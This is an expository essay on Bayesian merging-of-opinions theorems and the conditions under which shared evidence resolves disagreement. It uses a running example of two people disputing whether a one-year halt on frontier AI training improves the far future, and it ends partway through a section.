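# Merging-of-Opinions Theorems and Whether Inquiry Resolves Long-Run Disagreement

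## Probabilities, shared evidence and a dispute about AI

Merging-of-opinions theorems in probability theory show that, under certain conditions, people who start with different opinions come to agree if they learn the same things and revise their opinions by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known of these theorems in 1962. It appeals to philosophers and statisticians largely because it addresses a worry about objectivity. Many of them treat a probability as one person's degree of confidence, and hold that two reasonable people may begin with different ones. Science done on that basis can look like a matter of taste. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, quotes a 1963 passage in which Edwards, Lindman and Savage reply that initially different opinions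 approximately merge, and that this is one reason people call empirical research objective.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, as evidence accumulates without end. Real disputes stop long before that, usually because somebody has to decide. Disputes over whether an AI policy makes the far future better or worse are hard to resolve because the evidence that would settle them may come after the decision or never.

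### Ana, Ben and a one-year halt

Suppose governments are considering a one-year halt to frontier training, during which no developer may train an AI model more capable than those that already exist. Let S be the claim that the halt would make the far future better than it would otherwise be. Ana gives S a probability of 0.7, and Ben gives it 0.35. Each assigns almost all the remaining probability to the halt making the far future worse, because both consider the chance of an exact tie negligible. They disagree about the sign of the intervention, which is whether its total effect, including its effect on the far future, is good or bad compared with not intervening.

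The halt could help if researchers used the year to find out why AI systems escape human control and fixed the problem before anyone built a system powerful enough to make such a failure permanent. It could backfire if careful developers obeyed while a careless one kept training in secret and built the system that shapes the following centuries. Both outcomes are about equally easy to imagine, and Ana and Ben have considered both. They disagree about how likely each is and about much of what would follow.

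They would agree on which of any two complete histories of the world was better, so their dispute is about facts. The merging theorems cover differences in probabilities but not in values. Two people who agreed about every consequence of the halt could still disagree about whether it was good, and further evidence about the consequences need not bring them together.

A bystander might reject both Ana's 0.7 and Ben's 0.35 because nothing either of them knows supports a figure at all. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate grounds for judging an act's total consequences better than, worse than or equal to another's. Greaves's *Cluelessness* starts from the observation that most of the consequences of any action are unpredictable at the time of decision. In lecture slides on the same subject, Greaves raises the fear that we may never even "have the faintest idea" which of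 two actions will turn out better overall.

### Degrees of belief and odds

Ana's 0.7 is a degree of belief, a measure of how confident she is on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the idea through betting. Someone whose degree of belief in a claim is 0.7 should find it acceptable to pay $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Ben would pay at most $35 for the same ticket. The link to betting is rough, because a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price, but it shows why degrees of belief have to fit together. Someone with a degree of belief of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 for a ticket on the first and $30 for a ticket on the second. Exactly one of the tickets pays $100, so this person loses $5 whatever happens.

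Coherence of this sort rules out very little, and Ana's and Ben's opinions are both coherent. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent starting point is permissible. Objective Bayesians also typically require people to spread their confidence evenly over certain possibilities unless they have a reason not to, a rule the Encyclopedia describes as a long-standing source of controversy. The merging theorems matter most to subjective Bayesians, who have no grounds for telling Ben that 0.35 was the wrong starting point and would like to say that it won't matter in the end.

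A person's prior is that person's set of probabilities before taking in some piece of evidence, and the posterior is the set after. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so Ana's odds on S are 7 to 3 and Ben's are 7 to 13. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

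The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a medical example. One person in a hundred has a certain condition. A test comes out positive for 95% of those who have it and for 5% of those who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. A doctor who starts from the base rate has prior odds of 1 to 99. A positive test raises the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of about 0.16, so the patient still probably doesn't have the condition.

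A second doctor, who knows something about the patient's family, starts at 0.1. The same positive test raises this doctor's probability to about 0.68, and the gap between the two doctors grows from 0.09 to 0.52. A second positive result, from a test whose errors are independent of the first's, brings them to roughly 0.79 and 0.98, and a third brings them to 0.986 and 0.999. The gap widens before it closes, even though the second doctor's odds remain eleven times the first's throughout. It closes because both doctors' odds become so large that a factor of eleven makes little difference to the probabilities.

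The example depends on both doctors using 19. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), scientists often design experiments so that everyone can know the likelihoods, and any dispute over what the results mean is then about the priors. Nobody has designed such an experiment for the halt, and Ana and Ben could easily disagree about how much weight to give a piece of news as well as about their priors.

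### Null sets and the distance between opinions

Updating by multiplication cannot raise a probability from zero, so a person who gives probability zero to a coin's having two heads will still give it zero after a thousand heads in a row. An event to which a person gives probability zero is a null set for that person. In small problems null sets can fairly be regarded as dogmatism, but in large ones nobody can avoid them. Nielsen and Stewart use the example of an infinitely fine dart thrown at the line from 0 to 1. Each exact point has probability zero, yet the dart lands on one of them, so probability zero is not quite the same as impossibility.

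The theorems depend on how one person's null sets compare with another's. A prior P is absolutely continuous with respect to a prior Q when every null set of Q is also a null set of P. Suppose Ben gives probability zero to the coin's having two heads and Ana gives it one in a million. Then Ana's prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, even though their numbers are the same for most purposes. If she gave it 0.99 and he gave it 0.01, the difference would be no obstacle, because the size of a disagreement doesn't matter unless only one of them assigns zero. When the condition holds in both directions, the two have shared null sets. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, describes this as agreeing on which events are possible. Ana's 0.7 and Ben's 0.35 for S meet the condition, but it must also hold for every other event on which they have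 an opinion.

The theorems also use a single measure of how much two people disagree overall, called total variation distance. It is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. It ranges from 0, when they agree on everything, to 1, when one is certain of an event to which the other gives probability 0. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts assess a race among four candidates. They disagree most about the first candidate, to whom one expert gives a probability of 1/6 and the other 1/2, so the distance is 1/3.

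Total variation distance is a strict measure of disagreement. QuantEcon simulated a skeptic who expects a coin to land heads about one time in nine and an optimist who expects heads eight times in nine. Both watched the same 600 flips of a coin whose true chance of heads was 0.65. By the end, their probabilities of heads on the next flip differed by only about one percentage point. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future sequence had fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, which is still large. They gave noticeably different probabilities to claims about the long run, such as that the share of heads would settle below about 0.64. Merging, in the sense Blackwell and Dubins proved, means that the total variation distance between two people's posteriors goes to zero as their shared evidence grows.

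### Evidence as an ever finer partition

Mathematically, evidence is represented by a partition, which divides the possibilities into groups so that each possibility falls into exactly one group. Liang gives an example with six possible states of the world and a person whose information divides them into {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. If the true state is 2, this person learns only that it is 1, 2 or 3. Learning more means moving to a finer partition, where each new group fits inside an old one. If a coin is tossed forever, the first toss divides all the possible sequences into two groups, the second divides them into four, and so on.

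Evidence is shared when both people learn the same group at every stage and both can update on it. For the second condition, Nielsen and Stewart require that any evidence with positive probability for one person also has positive probability for the other. Otherwise, if that evidence arrives, Bayes' rule cannot give the other person a posterior. If Ben had given probability zero to a newspaper ever exposing a secret training run, and a newspaper then did, the rule would require him to divide by zero.

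Evidence is complete when, in the limit, it settles every event in question. Endless coin tosses settle every question about the sequence of heads and tails, including the long-run share of heads, but they never settle who minted the coin. Whether a stream of evidence is complete therefore depends on what people are asking. Ana and Ben are asking about S, so a complete stream would eventually have to settle both how the far future goes with the halt and how it would have gone without it.

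### Agreement, truth and better decisions

Suppose two people are each sure that a coin is either fair or two-headed, but disagree about which. The coin is in fact bent and lands heads three times in four. When it first lands tails, both rule out the two-headed coin and become certain that the coin is fair. They now agree, but they are both wrong, and more tosses will not help because each gave the truth probability zero before they began.

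Nielsen and Stewart distinguish agreement from truth and use a separate theorem for each. According to one, a Bayesian who is given complete evidence gives probability 1 to ending up at the truth about every event in question. The other, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, is about two people coming to agree. Both results hold almost surely, which means with probability 1 according to the prior of the person concerned, and in the bent coin case that was no guarantee. *Merging and Testing Opinions* connects agreement to truth through a second reading of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, in which the process that generates the data replaces one of the two people. If the other person's initial opinion is compatible with that process, merging with it amounts to making accurate predictions. The two people with the bent coin did not meet that condition, and they had no way of checking whether they did.

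A decision can improve without agreement or the whole truth. Suppose analysts find a way to write the halt so that it lapses for everybody as soon as any developer breaks it. Ana might give the new version a 0.85 chance of improving the far future and Ben might give it 0.5. They are as far apart as before, but both may well think the governments now have a better policy to consider. Agreement can also come too late to improve the decision. If Ana's and Ben's opinions finally merge in thirty years' time, they will agree and perhaps have the truth, but the governments will long since have ordered the halt or dropped it.

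People who have thought about such disputes give roughly four answers to what Ana and Ben should expect from further inquiry. The optimistic answer, based on Blackwell and Dubins, is that people with shared null sets who keep learning from the same complete evidence should each expect their disagreement to disappear. Nielsen and Stewart object that rationality does not require absolute continuity, which already builds in a great deal of initial agreement, and that without it two faultless Bayesians may disagree forever. Others hold that no inquiry open to Ana and Ben will settle whether the halt is good or bad overall, because, as DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness*, we understand any act's total consequences too coarsely to justify preferring it to another on impartial grounds. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, represents the view that a hard question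 is not necessarily hopeless, and that inquiry is worth pursuing even if nobody can promise that it will end in agreement.

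## The case that shared evidence brings opinions together

The idea that shared evidence brings opinions together is much older than the theorem. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described several people trying to find the speed of light. One observes the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use the methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their first results may differ, but as each of them improves their method, the results move steadily towards the same value. Peirce thought that in all scientific research, investigators could start with completely opposed views and still be led to the same conclusion, whether or not they wanted to reach it.

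Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", where "fated" means only that the agreement is sure to happen. Elsewhere he argued that a scientific method must make "the ultimate conclusion of every man" the same, even though the circumstances that affect people's beliefs vary from person to person. An institution that imposes opinions by authority can't produce such agreement, if only because it can attend to just a few important subjects.

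Peirce himself raised the objection that some facts are lost for good, such as the contents of the ancients' lost books. He replied that nobody is entitled to assume that inquiry would never answer a question with a clear meaning. As an example, he noted that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. He also conceded that human perversity might delay agreement, perhaps for as long as the human race lasts. His claim is therefore about where investigation would lead if people carried it far enough, and he offered it as a hope, without proof.

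In the same essay, Peirce held that what would happen in circumstances that never arise is a question of how best to arrange the facts, not a question of fact. This complicates Ana and Ben's case because S compares a future with the halt to one without it, and at most one of those will happen. Peirce's hope clearly extends to how the future actually goes, but less clearly to that comparison.

### Savage on where objectivity comes from

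*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) includes a lecture that the statistician Leonard Savage gave in London in 1959. Savage disagreed with critics of subjective probability who complained that science must be objective and that correct reasoning must lead from given evidence to a single right conclusion. He argued that we can learn from data how to modify our opinions, but never which opinion is justifiable in the first place. He attributed whatever objectivity scientists enjoy in practice to the tendency of diverse opinions to converge "under the weight of evidence".

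Savage's argument relies on people agreeing about the likelihood ratios, as the two doctors did, while their priors remain personal and vague. As results accumulate, the part they agree on grows, but the part they dispute stays the same size. Savage said that the agreed part also consists of opinions, and that experienced statisticians seldom take their models literally.

Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, traces the merging theorems back to Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*, published in 1954, nine years before Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote about why people call empirical research objective. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions" with the clarity of its results. On this view, people who disagree as much after an experiment as they did before need a better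 one.

### A coin and two priors

Suppose Ana and Ben set the halt aside and toss a bent coin. Neither knows its chance of landing heads. Ana expects heads and Ben expects tails, and each spreads probability over every chance between 0 and 1. The Beta family of priors is convenient here. Someone with a Beta(a, b) prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of a/(a + b), and updates by adding one to a for each head and one to b for each tail.

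If Ana's prior for a coin's chance of heads is Beta(8, 2) and Ben's is Beta(2, 8), their initial probabilities of heads are 0.8 and 0.2. After n tosses with k heads, Ana's probability of heads on the next toss is (8 + k)/(10 + n) and Ben's is (2 + k)/(10 + n). The difference is 6/(10 + n), which does not depend on k, so their forecasts would approach each other at the same rate even if every toss landed tails.

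| Tosses | Heads | Ana's probability of heads next | Ben's probability of heads next | Difference | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.6000 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.618 | 0.564 | 0.0545 | about 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.602 | 0.596 | 0.0059 | about 0.15 |

The last column measures their disagreement about the whole future sequence of tosses. This disagreement falls much more slowly than their disagreement about the next toss, as it did for QuantEcon's skeptic and optimist.

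Savage warned that this kind of convergence is not uniform, because no fixed amount of data is enough for every possible prior. Suppose a third person starts with Beta(2,000, 8,000). Like Ben, this person begins at 0.2, but is far more sure of it. After the same 1,000 tosses, the third person has moved only to 0.236, and would need a million tosses, 600,000 of them heads, to reach the 0.596 that Ben reached after a thousand. The statistician R. A. Fisher had taken the convergence of opinions in large samples as a sign that people should be able to draw conclusions from the data alone, without any prior. Savage replied that even weighty evidence does not confine all opinions to a small range. The example supports Savage, since the data eventually outweigh the third person's prior, but after any given number of tosses some priors would still have a large influence.

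### The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins

The coin is an easy case, because Ana and Ben agree about everything except its bias. Blackwell and Dubins proved that much less agreement is enough. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, lists the theorem as one of three cornerstones that Blackwell laid, and summarizes it by saying that all rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data. In the theorem itself, a condition on null sets takes the place of "not too opinionated":

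Suppose two people have priors P and Q over the same events and update by Bayes' rule on the same stream of increasing and complete evidence. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then P assigns probability 1 to merging, which means that the total variation distance between their posteriors goes to zero.

Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, state two technical conditions. The priors must be countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The posteriors must themselves be proper probability functions, which is automatic if the evidence at each stage divides the possibilities into finitely many groups.

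By the theorem, if Ana's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, she is certain that their opinions will merge, but he may not be. If their priors assign probability 0 to the same events, both are certain. Zaffora Blando reports that Kalai and Lehrer proved the converse in 1994. If Ana is certain that her opinions will merge with Ben's, her prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to his, so no weaker condition is enough for merging in this sense.

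The result is strong because it covers every event at once. Once the total variation distance is below 0.01, Ana's and Ben's probabilities for any event differ by less than one percentage point, whether the event concerns the next toss or the next million. Zaffora Blando points out that this includes events no finite amount of evidence could settle, such as those about the share of heads in an endless sequence. Kalai and Lehrer also studied weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next observation or the near future. Two people whose opinions merge weakly could still disagree about the far future, which is the subject of Ana and Ben's dispute.

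### Why it is true

The proof tracks how much more weight Ana gives to the possibilities than Ben does. An example from QuantEcon, small enough to check by hand, has five possible states of the world. Ben gives each a probability of 0.2. Ana gives 0 to the first, 0.2 to each of the next three and 0.4 to the fifth. They will first learn whether the true state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}, and then learn exactly which state it is.

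Ana gives probability 0 to every event to which Ben gives probability 0, so her prior is a reweighted version of his. For each state, her probability is his times a multiplier, Z. In the example, Z is 0 for the first state, 1 for the next three and 2 for the fifth. Mathematicians call Z the density of P with respect to Q. The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a density exists whenever P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, even when there are infinitely many states. Without absolute continuity the proof would fail at this step, because if Ana gave 0.4 to a state to which Ben gave 0, no multiplier could turn his probability into hers.

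Ana and Ben don't know the true state, so they don't know the true value of Z either. Let Zₙ be the average of Z according to Ben's posterior after n pieces of evidence. It also equals Ana's prior probability for the evidence so far divided by Ben's. If they learn that the state is in {3, 4, 5}, to which Ana gave 0.8 and Ben 0.6, then Z₁ is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. If they learn that it is in {1, 2}, then Z₁ is 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. Before the first observation, Ben's expectation of Z₁ is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1, which equals Z₀. Zₙ is a martingale under Ben's probabilities, meaning that his expectation of its next value always equals its present value.

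Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero approaches a finite limit with probability 1, so Ben gives probability 1 to Zₙ doing so. The intuition is that Zₙ behaves like the price of a share in a fair game. If the price swung between 1 and 2 for ever, an investor could repeatedly buy at 1 and sell at 2, making an unlimited expected profit while never having more than 1 at risk, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit is Z itself, because the evidence is complete and so eventually determines the true value of Z.

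The bent coin example shows this settling. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Ana has given the observed sequence about 9.3 times the probability that Ben has. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the ratio is about 11.1. If the share of heads stays near 0.6, the ratio will level off at about 11.4, because Ana and Ben will be making almost the same forecasts.

The next step is to write the distance between the posteriors in terms of these ratios. After n pieces of evidence, Ana's posterior is a reweighted version of Ben's, with Z/Zₙ as the multiplier. The event they disagree about most consists of all the states where this multiplier is above 1. What Ana adds there she must take away elsewhere, since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, and so the distance is half the average gap between the multiplier and 1:

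dₙ = (Ben's average of |Z − Zₙ|) / (2Zₙ)

Here Ben takes the average using his posterior. Suppose Ana and Ben have learned that the state is in {3, 4, 5}. The values of Z are 1, 1 and 2, and Z₁ is 4/3, so the gaps are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Their average is 4/9, and dividing by 8/3 gives a distance of 1/6. This matches a direct check, in which Ana now gives state 5 a probability of 1/2 and Ben gives it 1/3, a difference of 1/6.

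It remains to show that the fraction goes to zero. Its denominator approaches 2Z, and Ana is certain that Z is above zero, because the states where it is zero have no probability for her. The numerator is an average, so states with tiny probabilities and enormous values of Z could keep it above zero even though Zₙ approaches Z. To rule this out, we can split Z at some high level M. The part below M is bounded, and its contribution to the average shrinks to zero. The part above M contributes, in the limit, at most twice the amount by which the true value of Z exceeds M. Since the true value is finite, a large enough M makes that limit zero as well. The numerator therefore goes to zero while the denominator doesn't, and the posteriors merge.

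The small example also shows two limits on what has been proved. Ben gives probability 0.2 to the first state, which Ana has ruled out. If that state is the true one, Ana will have given the second observation probability zero, and Bayes' rule will not define a posterior for her. Ana therefore assigns probability 1 to merging, while Ben assigns it only 0.8. The distance also doesn't have to shrink at every step. It starts at 0.2, and Ana expects it to average 0.233 after the first observation, although the second will bring it to zero.

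The proof uses completeness only to show that Zₙ approaches Z. If the evidence never settles who minted the coin, Zₙ instead approaches an average of Z over the possibilities that remain open, and Ana and Ben may disagree about the minting for ever. The theorem still applies to every event that the evidence settles in the limit. Similarly, they could come to agree about everything anyone will ever observe concerning the halt and still disagree about S, if no observation bears on what would have happened without the halt.

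### Agreement without the truth, and the truth without agreement

Doob's result about martingales also explains a separate theorem, that a Bayesian who will receive complete evidence assigns probability 1 to her opinions converging to the truth. Ana's successive probabilities for an event form a martingale, so she is certain that they will approach some limit. If the evidence is complete enough to settle the event eventually, the limit is 1 if the event is true and 0 if it is false. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version of this theorem in 1982 for hypotheses expressed as sentences of a formal language rich enough to include arithmetic.

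Two people who both reach the truth will eventually agree on each event, but agreement may take longer on some events than on others. At any stage, they could still be far apart on events further in the future. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is needed to rule this out and show that their opinions merge. Merging doesn't require either person to know the answer. After 1,000 tosses, Ana and Ben give almost the same probability to heads on the next toss, though neither knows how it will land.

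A coin whose chance of heads is exactly 0.6 shows a further difference between the two ideas. Ana and Ben each spread their probability smoothly over all the values from 0 to 1, so both give probability zero to the chance being exactly 0.6. QuantEcon notes that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover a coin like this, because a guarantee that holds with probability 1 can have exceptions, and any single value might be among them. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that Ana and Ben will come to agree here too. Somebody who knows the true chance, however, is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.6. Ana and Ben will always give that claim probability zero, so the total variation distance between either of them and the informed person stays at 1. Their forecasts of the next toss still approach 0.6.

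### Blurred evidence, whole groups and limited reasoners

The classical theorem assumes that both people become certain of each piece of evidence, but real evidence is often less clear. Suppose Ana gives S a probability of 0.3 if some developer has already built a hidden data centre and 0.8 if nobody has. She gives the hidden data centre a probability of 0.2, so her probability for S is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.7. A blurred satellite photograph then raises her probability for the data centre to 0.6. Under a rule known as Jeffrey conditioning, she keeps the 0.3 and the 0.8 and changes only their weights, so her probability for S drops to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.5.

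Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, found that the opinions of people who learn in this way still merge if the evidence is uncertain but "solid". Solid evidence leads both people to the same new probability for what they have observed, so Ben would also end up at 0.6 for the data centre, whatever he thought before. If the evidence is "fluid", merging can fail. For example, the photograph might multiply each person's odds by six. That would take Ana from 0.2 to 0.6, but if Ben had started at 0.5, it would take him to about 0.86, and they would disagree even about what they had seen.

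According to Stewart and Nielsen, the result for solid evidence also requires that each person's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, and that updating never turn events with negligible prior probability into serious possibilities. Huttegger concluded that consensus nearly always emerges in some important special cases, but that in many other situations people can rationally go on disagreeing. His work supports the optimist's view where Ana and Ben can agree on how to read the evidence, but a lot of the evidence about AI policy is closer to the fluid kind.

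Merging also extends from pairs of people to groups. Schervish and Seidenfeld proved in 1990 that it holds for an entire set of opinions if they all share null sets and each is a weighted average of opinions on one finite list. Two such averages cannot be further apart than the two most distant opinions on the list, so when the listed opinions merge, their averages do too. Stewart and Nielsen extended this to Jeffrey conditioning, and they point out that the set can also represent one person who finds a single probability too precise and holds a range. The bystander who rejected both 0.7 and 0.35 might be in this position, and under these conditions could expect shared evidence to narrow the range towards a single number.

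Another worry is that the theorem is about ideal reasoners, who can have priors that no computer could calculate. Zaffora Blando considers people whose priors are computable, and replaces the condition on null sets with one about randomness. A stream of data is random for a person if it passes every test in a certain class of computable statistical tests based on that person's prior. Random streams are unpredictable from one observation to the next but orderly in the long run. For example, if a person believes a coin is fair, the share of heads in any stream that is random for them must settle at one half. Two people who agree about which streams are random therefore expect the same large-scale regularities in nature.

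Zaffora Blando shows that this agreement is enough for merging under nearly all the standard definitions of randomness. If every stream that is random for Ana is also random for Ben, then Ana's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, and merging follows from the original theorem. The exception is the weakest definition, weak 1-randomness, which doesn't even require the share of heads to settle down. The result doesn't cover any pair of people whom Blackwell and Dubins's theorem didn't already cover, but it helps the optimist by giving a reason why two people might satisfy the theorem's condition. It is hard for anyone to assess whether they share the same null sets, but it seems that two scientists in the same field could honestly say they expect the same kinds of long-run regularity.

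### What Ana and Ben could expect

Critics object to absolute continuity and to a guarantee that rests on each person's own prior, and the theorem gives no date by which anyone will agree. But if Ana and Ben share null sets and keep learning from the same complete evidence, each should be certain that their disagreement about S will shrink below any margin, along with every other disagreement they have about the world. This holds even though one of them started at 0.7 and the other at 0.35, and neither has to give way in advance or accept a third person's prior as correct. Both would also be certain beforehand that they could disagree forever only if a condition had failed: they had not really shared the evidence, they had not both updated on it by Bayes' rule, the evidence had left S open, or one of them had ruled out from the start something the other thought possible.

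## The case that the theorem assumes the agreement it delivers

Critics of the merging theorem accept its proof but object to its main condition. For Ana to be certain that her opinions will merge with Ben's, her prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to his, meaning that he must give positive probability to every event that she does. The critics think this condition, though it sounds like a mild rule against dogmatism, requires so much agreement in advance that the theorem adds little to it.

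### A bet that both sides expect to win

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, showed how strong the condition is by proving the theorem in a new way. Suppose Ana is certain that a coin is fair, while Ben is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss they agree that Ana will pay Ben $9 if it lands heads, and Ben will pay Ana $11 if it lands tails. Ana expects to gain $1 a toss on average, because 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1. Ben also expects to gain $1, because 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1. If they repeat the bet for ever, the law of large numbers makes each certain that their own average gain will settle at the expected $1 a toss, an outcome to which the other gives probability zero.

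Miller and Sanchirico showed that any disagreement that never dies out leads to a series of bets like this. Whenever Ana's and Ben's probabilities for some future event differ by more than a fixed margin, they can bet on it, wait for the result, then bet again the next time they do. If such differences keep arising, they can bet for ever, and each will be certain of winning in the long run. So people who agree about which events have probability zero can't expect to go on disagreeing, as Blackwell and Dubins proved.

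The proof also shows how strong the condition is. If Ben is certain that some average or frequency will settle at a particular value, Ana must be certain of the same value, and the same holds for every statistic anyone could define. Two people who had checked that they agreed this much before seeing any evidence would hardly need the theorem to conclude that their opinions will end up close together.

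### Why nobody can keep every possibility open

An obvious reply is that reasonable people give at least a little probability to every possibility. Philosophers call this regularity. It works well for a die, because two people who give positive probability to each of the six faces have the same null sets.

No one can give positive probability to every endless sequence of coin tosses. A person can give a probability above 1/10 to at most nine sequences, above 1/100 to at most ninety-nine, and so on, so all the sequences with positive probability fit on a single numbered list. But endless sequences of heads and tails are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list can contain them all. Almost every sequence must therefore get probability zero, however open-minded the person is.

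Miller and Sanchirico suspect that absolute continuity became popular because people carry over their intuitions from finite cases. With finitely many outcomes, the uniform prior is the most open-minded, since every other prior is absolutely continuous with respect to it. But over infinite sequences of coin tosses, the uniform prior is a very strong opinion. Someone who holds it is certain, before seeing any tosses, that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, and therefore that the long-run share of heads will be exactly one half.

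Ana and Ben could avoid this problem by choosing their models from one numbered list and each giving every model on it positive probability. They would then share null sets. Miller and Sanchirico reply that the two would still have to agree on a list beforehand, and there are uncountably many possible lists. They add that in a game, a player's best response to the strategies on a list may not itself be on the list.

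At least one list of hypotheses is a natural candidate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses Solomonoff's theory of induction, which can be understood as giving some weight to every hypothesis whose predictions a computer could calculate. Two people who both did this and considered no other hypotheses would satisfy the condition. The list is broad, which makes the charge of arbitrariness less convincing. But no computer could carry out the resulting calculations, and nobody forms opinions about AI policy in anything like this way.

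Nielsen and Stewart ask why rationality should require absolute continuity at all, and whose prior Ana's should be absolutely continuous with respect to. In large spaces, no prior can serve as a neutral standard, because the others can't all be absolutely continuous with respect to it. Even a suitable third person's prior might not help. Suppose Clara thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 60% chance of landing heads. Ana is certain that it is fair, and Ben is certain that the chance is 60%. Both their priors are absolutely continuous with respect to Clara's, yet they contradict each other. Other rules of rationality don't settle the matter either. The Principal Principle, for example, requires people to match their degrees of belief to the chances they know, but it usually fixes only a small part of a prior.

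The philosopher John Earman suggested in 1992 that decisions about what to give probability zero might help to define a scientific community. If so, members of the same community would satisfy the condition by definition. Nielsen and Stewart object that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Earman's suggestion also wouldn't help Ana and Ben, who could find out whether they belonged to the same community only by comparing their null sets.

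One way to gauge how common agreement about null sets is among all possible priors is to pick two at random, as Miller and Sanchirico did in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*. We can picture a prior as an endlessly branching tree, with a number at each fork for the probability that the next observation is a one. If we fill in Ana's tree at random and then Ben's, nothing connects her number at a distant fork to his. Miller and Sanchirico found that, with probability 1, two priors drawn this way have no chance of coming to agree even about the next observation.

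This suggests that when people come to agree, it is largely because their priors already shared some structure. Bayes' rule moves them along their trees but doesn't affect the numbers they wrote there. This doesn't show that real people are likely to disagree forever, since nobody draws a prior at random, and Ana and Ben have lived in the same world and read many of the same things.

### Consensus or polarization

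Absolute continuity can hold to a degree, and Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when it does. Any prior P can be split into two parts:

P = d × Pᵃ + (1 − d) × Pˢ

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ is certain of some event to which Q gives probability zero. The number d, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Nielsen and Stewart call their result the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law:

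Suppose two people have priors P and Q and update by Bayes' rule on the same stream of increasing and complete evidence. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q to degree d, then P assigns probability d to merging and probability 1 − d to the total variation distance between their posteriors going to 1.

When d is 1, this is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Otherwise Ana can think of her prior as a lottery between Pᵃ and Pˢ. With probability d the data follow Pᵃ, and the original theorem applies. With probability 1 − d they follow Pˢ, and Ana becomes certain of something to which Ben gives probability zero whatever the evidence. These are the only two outcomes, so it would be incoherent for Ana to give any positive probability to the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever.

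Suppose Ben spreads his probability evenly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1. Ana puts half of hers on the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other half as Ben does. Ben gives exact fairness probability zero because it is a single point in that range, so d is 0.5. Ana's prior differs from his only in the half she puts on fairness, so the total variation distance between their distributions always equals her current probability that the coin is exactly fair.

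| Tosses | Heads | Ana's probability of exact fairness, and the total variation distance | Ana's probability of heads next | Ben's probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 55 | 0.83 | 0.508 | 0.549 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.547 | 0.598 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.00000005 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, as in the last two rows, Ana's probability that the coin is fair falls towards zero as the tosses accumulate, and her opinions merge with Ben's. If the coin is fair, she becomes increasingly sure that it is, while Ben continues to give that hypothesis probability zero, and the distance between them approaches 1. Before the first toss, Ana thinks these two outcomes equally likely. But Ben is certain that their opinions will merge, because Ana gives positive probability to everything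 he thinks possible. So two people can disagree about whether they will ever agree without either having made a mistake.

This example relaxes the original condition only slightly. Ana and Ben still agree about which finite runs of tosses are possible, and differ only over a claim that no finite number of tosses could settle. Nielsen and Stewart take this as a sign that the classical theorem depends heavily on its assumption, since such a small change leaves only a chance of agreement instead of a guarantee. They see two ways to respond. One is to give up the idea that sound scientific method always lets people resolve disagreements through shared evidence. The other is to hold that sound method requires more than coherence and Bayes' rule, and to restrict the permissible priors, but then someone has to justify the restrictions.

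### Agreement about the next observation

In the table rows where the distance is growing, Ana's and Ben's forecasts of the next toss are still almost the same, which gives the optimist some support.

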